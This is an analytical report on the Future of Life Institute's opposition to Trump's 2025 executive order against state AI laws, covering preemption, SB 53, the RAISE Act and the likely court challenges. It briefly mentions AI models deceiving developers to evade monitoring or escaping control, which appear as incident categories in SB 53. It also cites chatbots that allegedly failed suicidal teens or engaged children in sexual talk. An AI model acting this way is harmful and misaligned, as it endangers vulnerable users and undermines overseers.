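# The Future of Life Institute's opposition to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws

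## The December 2025 order and the state laws it threatened

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order directs federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws, withhold some federal money from states that keep such laws, and draft a federal statute that would override them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, condemned the order as a way to shield AI companies from accountability. FLI drew wide attention in March 2023 with an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

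### Preemption, and two defeats in Congress

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state statute gives way where it conflicts with a valid federal one. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, and courts can also infer preemption, for instance when a company cannot obey both laws at once. A federal agency can preempt by rule, but only within powers that Congress gave it. A president cannot preempt state law alone, because an executive order is an instruction to the executive branch and does not bind state legislatures. Supporters of preemption therefore went to Congress first, where they tried and failed twice in 2025.

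They first tried to do this through the budget bill that Trump called "big" and "beautiful". The House passed it with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In June the Senate Commerce Committee released a version that tied the moratorium to $500 million in new funding for the federal Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that critics of an outright ban can invoke the anti-commandeering doctrine, which bars Congress from dictating what state legislatures enact, but a funding condition leaves states a choice, at least formally.

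Microsoft, Meta and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios wanted the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its champion, tried to save it by negotiating a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican. The talks failed, and Blackburn then joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to strike the whole provision, according to Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The amendment passed 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

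The Senate was probably less hostile to the idea than that count suggests. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. Democrats were united against it, so a handful of Republican defectors had already ensured its defeat, and its remaining supporters had little to gain by voting for it. Blackburn's objection was also conditional, since she opposed stopping states from protecting their citizens only until Congress had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

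The second attempt came in November, when Sacks and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, led a push to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. By 2 December Scalise had told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The compromise text released on Sunday 7 December left it out. The next day Trump announced that he would sign a "one rule" order that week.

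### The leaked draft

Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* that the administration had already circulated a six-page draft on 19 November, with the blunter title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The draft leaked, members of Congress from both parties objected, and the White House held it back. A user of the forum LessWrong posted the text as *Rumored Trump EO*. It was transcribed by machine with only a quick human check, so small differences in phrasing between the draft and the final order should be treated with some caution, though the large differences are clear.

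The draft criticized Colorado's anti-discrimination law and California's SB 53, which it called a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on speculative fear of catastrophe. It also blamed such laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The final order drops the criticism of California and the law's supporters, and Colorado's is the only state law it still mentions. It adds the word "onerous" to the description of the laws that federal officials are to list, along with the exceptions for child safety and other subjects. Its new opening section calls for a national framework under which "children are protected, censorship is prevented, copyrights are respected, and communities are safeguarded".

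The task force, the list of state laws, the funding conditions and the proceedings at two regulators all appear in both versions, mostly in the same words. The final order no longer names California's SB 53, but the law could still be a target. The order directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose or report information, and SB 53 is mainly a disclosure and reporting law.

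### What the order directs

The order's official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), has nine sections. Section 1 gives the reasons for the order, and section 2 states its policy, which is to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The instructions begin in section 3.

Section 3 of the order gave the Attorney General 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to establish an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. The first argument relies on the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits state laws that discriminate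 against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted.

Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, as well as laws that the Task Force should take up. The order does not define "onerous". At a minimum, the Secretary must list laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers, or the businesses that use their systems, to make disclosures that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

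**Section 5** ties federal funding to that list. By the same date, the Commerce Department had to issue a notice making states with onerous laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for BEAD non-deployment funds, the broadband money left over after networks are paid for. Every other agency must review its discretionary grants and decide whether it can attach a similar condition, but the order sets no deadline for this. To qualify for those grants, a state would have to refrain from enacting an offending law or, if it already has one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. It would not have to repeal the law.

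**Section 6** requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman has 90 days from the publication of the Commerce list, not from the order's signing. If the list were published on the last permitted day, the FCC's deadline would be 9 June 2026.

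Section 7 gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission until 11 March 2026 to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The statement must explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reconstructs the theory this way: a state cannot make a company sell a product that misleads consumers when federal law forbids misleading them. The order cites Colorado's law as an example, on the grounds that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

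Section 8 calls for Trump's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (then Sacks) and his Assistant for Science and Technology (Kratsios) to recommend legislation creating a federal framework that would preempt state laws conflicting with the order's policy. It sets no deadline. Section 9 is mostly standard language, including a requirement that agencies act consistently with applicable law.

The order signed on 11 December did not block or invalidate any state law, though press reports were often unclear about this. A summary line on the legal site Lawfare, above the report by Arroyo (2025), *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, described the order as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state AI rules, although Arroyo's account of the individual sections was accurate. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* had already explained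 that the November version did not directly preempt or invalidate any state law. To override a state law without the state's consent, the administration would have to win in court, adopt a valid federal rule or get a statute through Congress. In 2026, agencies and courts took up the separate question of whether the order's methods are lawful. Morrison Foerster told its clients to keep complying with state law in the meantime.

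The exceptions are narrower than many reports implied. Section 8(b) bars the legislative recommendation from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety protections, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), a state's own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". It doesn't mention the Task Force, the Commerce list or the grant conditions. As the order is written, the Justice Department could therefore sue over a state's child safety law, and the Commerce Department could call one onerous. Either step would be in tension with the sentence in section 1 about protecting children, but that sentence describes a future federal framework and doesn't bind anyone now. Writing soon after the signing, Morrison Foerster could not say whether California's SB 243 or New York's law on AI companions would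 be on the Commerce list.

### The state laws

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and placed duties on both the developers and the users of those systems. It never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original act was due to start on 30 June, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset AI Regulation* (2026).

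The state laws closest to FLI's concerns are California's and New York's, which address catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

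A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services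 a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers. Only the state Attorney General can seek civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers, so smaller ones face no such fine for failing to report. In effect, large developers write their own safety standards, and California can fine them for not following those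 standards. The law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

New York's legislature had gone further in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The Senate vote was 58 to 1. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the bill's most ambitious provision, a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

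New York's RAISE Act was still an unsigned bill when Trump signed his order. It had reached Governor Kathy Hochul on 9 December, and she had until 20 December to decide. A New York governor can send lawmakers proposed edits and sign once both sides agree, and Hochul was negotiating. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul's edits replaced the whole bill with SB 53's language, almost word for word.

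Hochul's proposal became known on the day Trump signed the federal order, and DLA Piper wondered whether the order was already having an effect. The order can hardly have caused the proposal, because Lapowsky's article described the proposal when Trump had only said that he would sign. The leaked draft of the order, however, had been circulating for three weeks. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources instead suspected pressure from a super PAC funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which had just launched an advertisement against Bores. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's stated reason from her signing memorandum, which was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

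Hochul signed the New York bill on 19 December, eight days after the order, after agreeing with legislators to amend it in the new year. Lawmakers won a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new state office but lost the ban on unsafe releases, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final terms, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, take effect on 1 January 2027.

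| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | At least one frontier model and over $100 million in training compute costs | A model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Release of dangerous models | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding, or a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred |
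| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The change from compute costs to revenue matters because a well-funded company can train a very powerful model before it earns much. Under the final terms, such a company escapes the main duties until its revenue is high enough. Hochul's rewrite also removed a provision on "knowledge distillation", the training of a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The provision's drafters had meant it to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

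In other respects New York now requires more than California. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while under SB 53 it must describe only how it "approaches" them. Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, it must also file a disclosure statement with the new office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services. The statement must name the developer's major owners and be renewed every two years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Large developers also pay the cost of running the scheme, and the office can write further reporting rules. New York's law has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower chapter.

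Both legislatures allowed for federal regulation. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Each state also lets its regulator accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

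## What FLI and its allies said against the order, and the case for it

Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, argued in a short statement that the December order shields AI companies from accountability and that every other industry has to meet legal safety requirements. He also argued that unregulated AI threatens children, communities and jobs, and that executive fiat has no democratic mandate. Government Technology's *Trump Signs Executive Order Reining in State AI Regulation* quotes him as saying that AI companies are "operating with impunity", while for drug manufacturers and hair salons "basic safety measures are not just expected, but legally required".

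Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act appears in press quotations from the statement. FLI had backed SB 53 separately. When Newsom signed it, Kleinman applauded him for "this vital legislation" (*Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, 2025). Andrew Gounardes, the state senator behind the RAISE Act, did mention his bill in his response to Trump (New York State Senate, *Trump's Reckless Ban on State AI Safeguards Puts Americans' Safety at Risk*, 2025).

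Kleinman had made the argument at greater length before Trump signed the order. On 22 November, three days after the draft leaked, he published an opinion article in TIME, *Banning AI Regulation Will Endanger American Kids* (2025), mainly opposing the plan to put preemption in the defense bill. He used chatbots that harm children as his examples and blamed "Big Tech". FLI describes its purpose as steering technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, but Kleinman did not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI, the dangers SB 53 addresses. He was presumably writing for readers who worry more about their children's phone use.

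### Accountability and "impunity"

"Impunity" is too strong a word, because general law already applies to AI companies and the order doesn't change that. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center points out that an executive order cannot rewrite state tort law, which lets people sue the makers of products that injure them. In 2024 the Tech Justice Law Project filed a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google on behalf of Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had died. Kleinman's own article mentions at least seven families suing over ChatGPT's alleged part in their children's deaths.

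State attorneys general can also use older laws. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a coalition letter to congressional leaders, lists several who have done so or prepared to. The Texas attorney general began investigating Character.AI, and those of California, New Jersey, Oregon and Massachusetts issued guidance on how existing state law applies to AI. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

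Such law acts mostly after harm, though. A family can bring a wrongful-death suit only once someone has died, whereas SB 53 makes a large developer publish its safety framework and report dangerous incidents whether or not anyone sues. The coalition letter adds that without a minimum of transparency about how an AI system works, regulators would find it "virtually impossible" to enforce even the general laws. In a letter that Transparency International U.S. (2025) published on 2 December, a whistleblower coalition supported a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers but refused to give up state laws in exchange, because reporting dangerous conduct leads to little enforcement if the conduct breaks no law.

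So a narrower version of Kleinman's accountability claim holds up. The order threatened rules that apply before anyone gets hurt, including some that would also produce evidence for later lawsuits, but it did not threaten the lawsuits themselves.

Whether the administration meant to protect companies is harder to establish. The order followed months of lobbying by AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order to Limit State-Level AI Regulations* (2025), and Government Technology cites a Public Citizen report that put the industry's spending on influence above $1 billion. This is good evidence that AI companies wanted the order, but Trump and Sacks may also have believed the reasons they gave. *CEOs usually favor less regulation* (Brady, 2025) also reported that some chief executives were unhappy with the order.

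Kleinman's comparison with other industries is also partly right. Drug makers need federal approval to sell a new drug, while hair salons answer mainly to state licensing boards, so the salon example supports his case for state power. But most software is sold in the United States without a safety license, and social media companies grew very large under light regulation. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* cites social media as a precedent Americans are keen not to repeat.

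In TIME, Kleinman wrote that the complaint about a patchwork of state laws could merit consideration "if there was, in fact, any federal law on AI". There was at least one, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Public Citizen's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish* is more accurate in calling federal AI regulation "virtually nonexistent".

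### Children, communities and jobs

FLI's most concrete evidence is of harm to children. Kleinman cited a leaked Meta policy document that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and a talking toy bear using OpenAI's technology that its maker withdrew after it gave advice on sex positions and where to find knives. The Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It’s Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025) describes a teenager who told a Character.AI companion 55 times that she was suicidal. Her parents say the chatbot never pointed her to help. Some of this evidence comes from allegations that courts had not yet tested, but the Meta document was the company's own.

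The administration replied that it would leave child-safety laws alone. "Kid safety, we're going to protect," Sacks said at the signing, according to Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025). This promise went further than the order's written exception for child safety. Two child-protection groups were unconvinced. Fairplay's *AI Executive Order Still Puts Children at Risk* (2025) gives "many reasons to be skeptical" of the exception. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* objects that the Commerce Secretary must consult the White House's AI advisers when listing onerous laws but need not consult anyone who works on online safety.

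FLI's point about jobs has much less to do with the order. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do nothing to stop companies from replacing workers with AI, and Colorado's act dealt with discrimination in hiring, a separate employment issue. Even a reader who shares Kleinman's fears about unemployment could conclude that striking down these three laws would have little effect on job losses.

### The democratic mandate

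Congress had refused preemption twice in 2025, and Kleinman emphasized the Senate's 99 to 1 vote. That count overstates senators' opposition to the idea, and the House had passed the moratorium as part of the budget bill. Kleinman also complained that Congress had only a week to consider preemption in the defense bill, with no debate in either chamber. Trump then pursued preemption by order, without any vote in Congress.

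Opponents also cited polls. Kleinman reported in TIME that more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats want robust AI regulation, and in October he had cited a finding that 82% of Republicans agree there should be limits on what AI may do. The Demand Progress coalition cited a Gallup finding that 80% of Americans want to maintain rules for AI and data security. Someone could agree with all three positions and still prefer a single federal law to 50 state ones.

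The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, asked about preemption itself in a survey with the polling firm YouGov and found Americans opposed by 3 to 1. The institute campaigns against preemption, so a poll from a neutral sponsor would have been more persuasive. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, reported in *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025) that large majorities of Democratic and independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to fight Trump, Cruz and Scalise on the issue. Party loyalty may explain part of that result. Preemption with nothing to replace the state laws was probably unpopular, but the polls are weaker evidence of how people would feel if a strong federal law came with it.

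The defenders' best answer on the mandate is that Trump won an election and that presidents routinely tell the Justice Department which cases to bring and agencies which policies to pursue. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the order gives the Justice Department and other agencies no new legal powers. Trump did not abolish state laws by decree, so the phrase "executive fiat" is inaccurate if that is what it means.

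Adam Billen, vice president of Encode, a nonprofit that works on child safety and AI risk, told NPR that even if courts overturned the whole order, "the chilling effect on states' willingness to protect their residents is going to be ...". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged states to "call the Administration's bluff", according to Government Technology. Public Citizen called the order a reward to Big Tech and "mostly bluster". By March 2026, FLI itself called the order "fairly weak" without Congress (Jones, 2026, *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations*).

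These positions are compatible only if the order worked mainly by intimidating states, and the early signs of that were mixed. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, though in weakened form. The same day, the lawyers VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) wrote in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that states showed no signs of backing down.

### Who else opposed it, and why

FLI's statement was one of many that week, most of them issued separately. Opponents had organized their joint letters earlier, and nearly all of those letters opposed preemption by Congress.

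| Date in 2025 | Signatories | Sent to | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Consumer, labor and civil rights groups, with Americans for Responsible Innovation | Congress | The moratorium |
| 19 November | A similar coalition, including CDT, EPIC, Public Citizen and Encode | Congressional leaders | Preemption in the defense bill |
| Late November | More than 290 state lawmakers of both parties | Congress | Preemption in the defense bill |
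| 25 November | 36 state attorneys general of both parties | Congress | Preemption in the defense bill |
| 5 December | 22 groups, mostly child-safety and family organizations | Trump | The planned executive order |

FLI's name does not appear on any of the three letters from advocacy groups. FLI made many of the same arguments as these groups, but the letters are not evidence that the groups were an FLI coalition.

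Civil liberties and consumer groups worried most about discrimination and the limits of presidential power. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the order dangerous because it displaces states from their role in keeping AI "safe, trustworthy, and nondiscriminatory", and unconstitutional because it changes the conditions on federal grants after the fact. Janai Nelson of the Legal Defense Fund, quoted in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*, warned of AI systems that perpetuate discrimination against Black people in jobs and housing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained in *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) that the order alludes to many risks from AI but adopts no specific policy on any of them.

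Among the groups opposing federal limits on state AI laws, the AI safety groups are the most similar to FLI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards, signed the May letter against the moratorium, published by the National Consumer Law Center as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

In November it publicized the state lawmakers' letter in MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. The Economic Security Project, which had co-sponsored AI safety legislation in California, said the order would leave federal agencies "harassing and haranguing states". The broad November coalition, which included many unions and arts organizations, also raised the catastrophic risk of AI helping to produce biological weapons, which Kleinman's TIME article did not mention.

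The child-safety groups wrote to Trump on 5 December, and their letter is the only one in the table aimed at the order. They granted that a patchwork of laws "could inhibit AI innovation", but objected that if Washington disabled state laws before passing strong federal ones, children would have no protection in between. They asked Trump to lead Congress toward a federal standard, through an ordinary bill that left states free to legislate on future threats.

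The opposition extended into Trump's own camp and included the Institute for Family Studies, which signed first. The institute's Michael Toscano told NPR that it made no sense "for a populist movement to cut out the people" on so important an issue. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who was proposing AI laws of his own, said that an executive order could not preempt state legislation but that Congress theoretically could. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah wanted an order that did not attack state laws. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had called the defense bill provision "terrible". These Republicans were defending the power of states as much as any particular AI rule, and DeSantis's argument would still allow a federal law that FLI might dislike.

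Attorneys general had a more practical interest, because they enforce state law. Forty of them wrote against the moratorium in May, according to *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* (Bedayn, 2025). In the November letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), 36 attorneys general cited scams, deepfakes and harmful conversations with children and older people, and proposed that states and the federal government work together. *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (JURIST, 2025) quotes their concern about "delusional generative AI outputs" that endanger mental health. Both letters were written to Congress before the order, so they are evidence of opposition to preemption in general. Newsom attacked the order itself in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025).

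### The case for the order

The order's defenders point first to the number of state laws. The Brennan Center, a critic of the order, counted more than 149 key AI laws in at least 40 states since 2019. California alone passed 42 in a decade, according to KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025). A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so it has to track every state's definitions, deadlines and reporting forms. According to the order's opening section, this burden falls hardest on start-ups. Unlike a company the size of Google, one with ten employees can't afford lawyers to follow 50 legislatures.

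The order's defenders have a democratic argument too. If a developer cannot practically build a separate model for California, California's rules govern what people in Texas and Ohio can use, even though those people can't vote for California's legislators. Vice President JD Vance made a partisan version of this argument, saying preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). But the argument doesn't depend on party. Congress is the only legislature that all Americans elect, and a national market is an ordinary reason for it to set a single rule.

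Trump himself emphasized China. "We have to be unified," he said at the signing, adding that China is unified because President Xi has the only vote. On this view, the United States is in a race whose outcome affects its security, and state legislators can slow American companies without being accountable for the result.

Sacks presented the order as a limited, interim measure. According to KION, he said it gave the administration "tools to push back on the most onerous and excessive state regulations" while it worked with Congress, and did not mean the administration would challenge every state AI law. In January 2026, a group of organizations also sought a temporary measure in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asking Congress to preempt certain state laws so that companies would have one predictable standard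 while it worked out a lasting framework.

The compliance cost is real, and some critics of the order acknowledge it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* concedes that a 50-state patchwork creates problems for companies working at national scale. But how large those problems are depends on the law. The argument about small firms applies well to Colorado's act, which put duties on ordinary businesses that used AI in important decisions, but poorly to SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall only on large developers. Schneier on Security also points out that other consumer industries already cope with local rules.

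Trump also said AI companies need "a central source of approval". Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model.

New York copied most of SB 53, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork, because nearly identical laws in two large states are much easier to comply with than two unrelated laws. But it strengthens the complaint about California, whose legislature had in effect drafted New York's law as well.

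The China argument is the weakest of the three against these particular laws. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents take staff time, but it is hard to see how that would make a company with half a billion dollars in revenue lose its lead. The administration had also just allowed Nvidia to sell its second-most advanced AI chips to China. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, who studies US-China competition, told NPR that, depending on the quantity, those sales could dilute America's "most significant advantage in the AI race".

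The best arguments for the order assume a federal standard, but none existed in December 2025. A national rule would spare start-ups 50 sets of paperwork and give Texans a say in it, but the order only told officials to draft one. The NYU center warned that until Congress acted, companies could treat state safeguards as optional while the lawsuits continued, and the firms with the largest legal teams would gain most from the uncertainty.

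## The order in the agencies and the courts in 2026

Without help from Congress, the administration could attack a state AI law by suing under the Dormant Commerce Clause, having a federal regulator preempt it, arguing that it compels speech, or withholding money from the state. Most of these methods look weak against a safety law like SB 53. By early December 2026 the administration had joined one company's lawsuit over a state AI law, supported another, and missed most of the order's deadlines.

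### Suing under the Dormant Commerce Clause

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set out the commerce argument in September 2025. It relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule requiring growers to pack the state's cantaloupes in Arizona. Under *Pike*, courts can still strike down a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses equally if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The firm argued that proposals such as the RAISE Act were unlikely to make anyone much safer, which would leave few benefits to weigh against the burden.

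Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, responded in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* by citing a newer case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). There the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pork came from other states. Under the majority opinion, state laws generally survive unless they deliberately favor in-state businesses. Bullock adds that the *Pike* court distinguished the cantaloupe rule from safety laws, a field where it had long accepted local regulation. Whether the RAISE Act makes New Yorkers safer is a policy judgment, and Bullock doubts that a federal judge would overrule the legislature on it.

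Bullock called the commerce argument "legally meritless" in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), the day after the draft order leaked. By December the wording had softened to "legally dubious", which is fairer because *Ross* left the *Pike* test in place and some other state's AI law might fail it.

SB 53 would probably survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. It treats developers in Texas and San Francisco the same, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so it would be hard to argue that the law protects local firms. Under *Pike*, a challenger would have to show that the cost of writing safety reports clearly outweighs any reduction in the risk of mass casualties, which nobody can measure well. The complaint that California ends up governing Texans is a better argument for a federal statute than for a lawsuit.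 It would be unlikely to succeed in court, where the pork producers made much the same argument about farmers in other states and lost.

### Preemption by a regulator

A disclosure standard from the FCC would be the most direct regulatory threat to SB 53, but the FCC's authority to write one is doubtful. The Communications Act lets the commission preempt some state laws on "telecommunications services" and "information services", and Bullock reads the precedents as placing AI systems in neither category. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, also studied the question and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

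Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it even harder for agencies to find new powers in existing statutes. Judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, and they expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency takes on a question of great economic importance. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had said only that the commission was "taking a look" at its powers. The FCC could still draft a standard for Congress to enact, but the preemption would then come from Congress.

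The FTC's theory is that a state can't require what federal law forbids as deception. This theory depends on how developers respond to a ban on algorithmic discrimination. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, the commission's eventual proposal concerns a developer that quietly adjusts accurate outputs to avoid uneven results across protected groups but still sells the system as accurate.

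Bullock finds several gaps in this argument. Colorado's original act covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so it could require an untruthful output only where another valid law already did. An altered output also doesn't necessarily deceive customers if the company tells them enough about it, and Colorado required extensive disclosures. As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used its deception powers to displace a state civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement can't normally preempt state law by itself, though companies could cite it in court.

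The FTC proposal's focus on disclosure seems especially damaging to the claim that state and federal law conflict. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would pursue companies that distort outputs toward *undisclosed* objectives. A company could then obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing what it had adjusted, which would remove most of the conflict.

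None of this reasoning reaches SB 53. A developer can comply with California's law without changing a single answer that its model gives.

### Challenging required disclosures as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies can invoke it too. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a company to give purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product, but much stricter when it requires opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California sided with X, Elon Musk's social network, against a state law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, holding that those reporting duties probably violated the First Amendment.

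A challenger could say the same of SB 53, which makes large developers publicly explain how they assess catastrophic risk, and people dispute whether such risks are real. California would answer that the companies are describing their own products and procedures in their own words. Bullock also notes that every frontier developer already publishes a safety protocol of this sort. The incident reports are easier to defend because they concern events and go to a state office.

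This is probably the best constitutional argument against SB 53, but the companies are the most natural ones to make it because their speech is at issue. The Justice Department would find it easier to join a company's suit than to bring its own.

### Conditions on broadband money

The order would threaten a state's BEAD money without having to establish what is wrong with the state's AI law. In June 2023 the Commerce Department divided the $42.45 billion program among 56 states and territories. Two years later it withdrew its approval for spending on anything except building networks, which left more than $21 billion in doubt. The order would make part of that money depend on a state's AI laws, a condition that did not exist when the states received their allocations.

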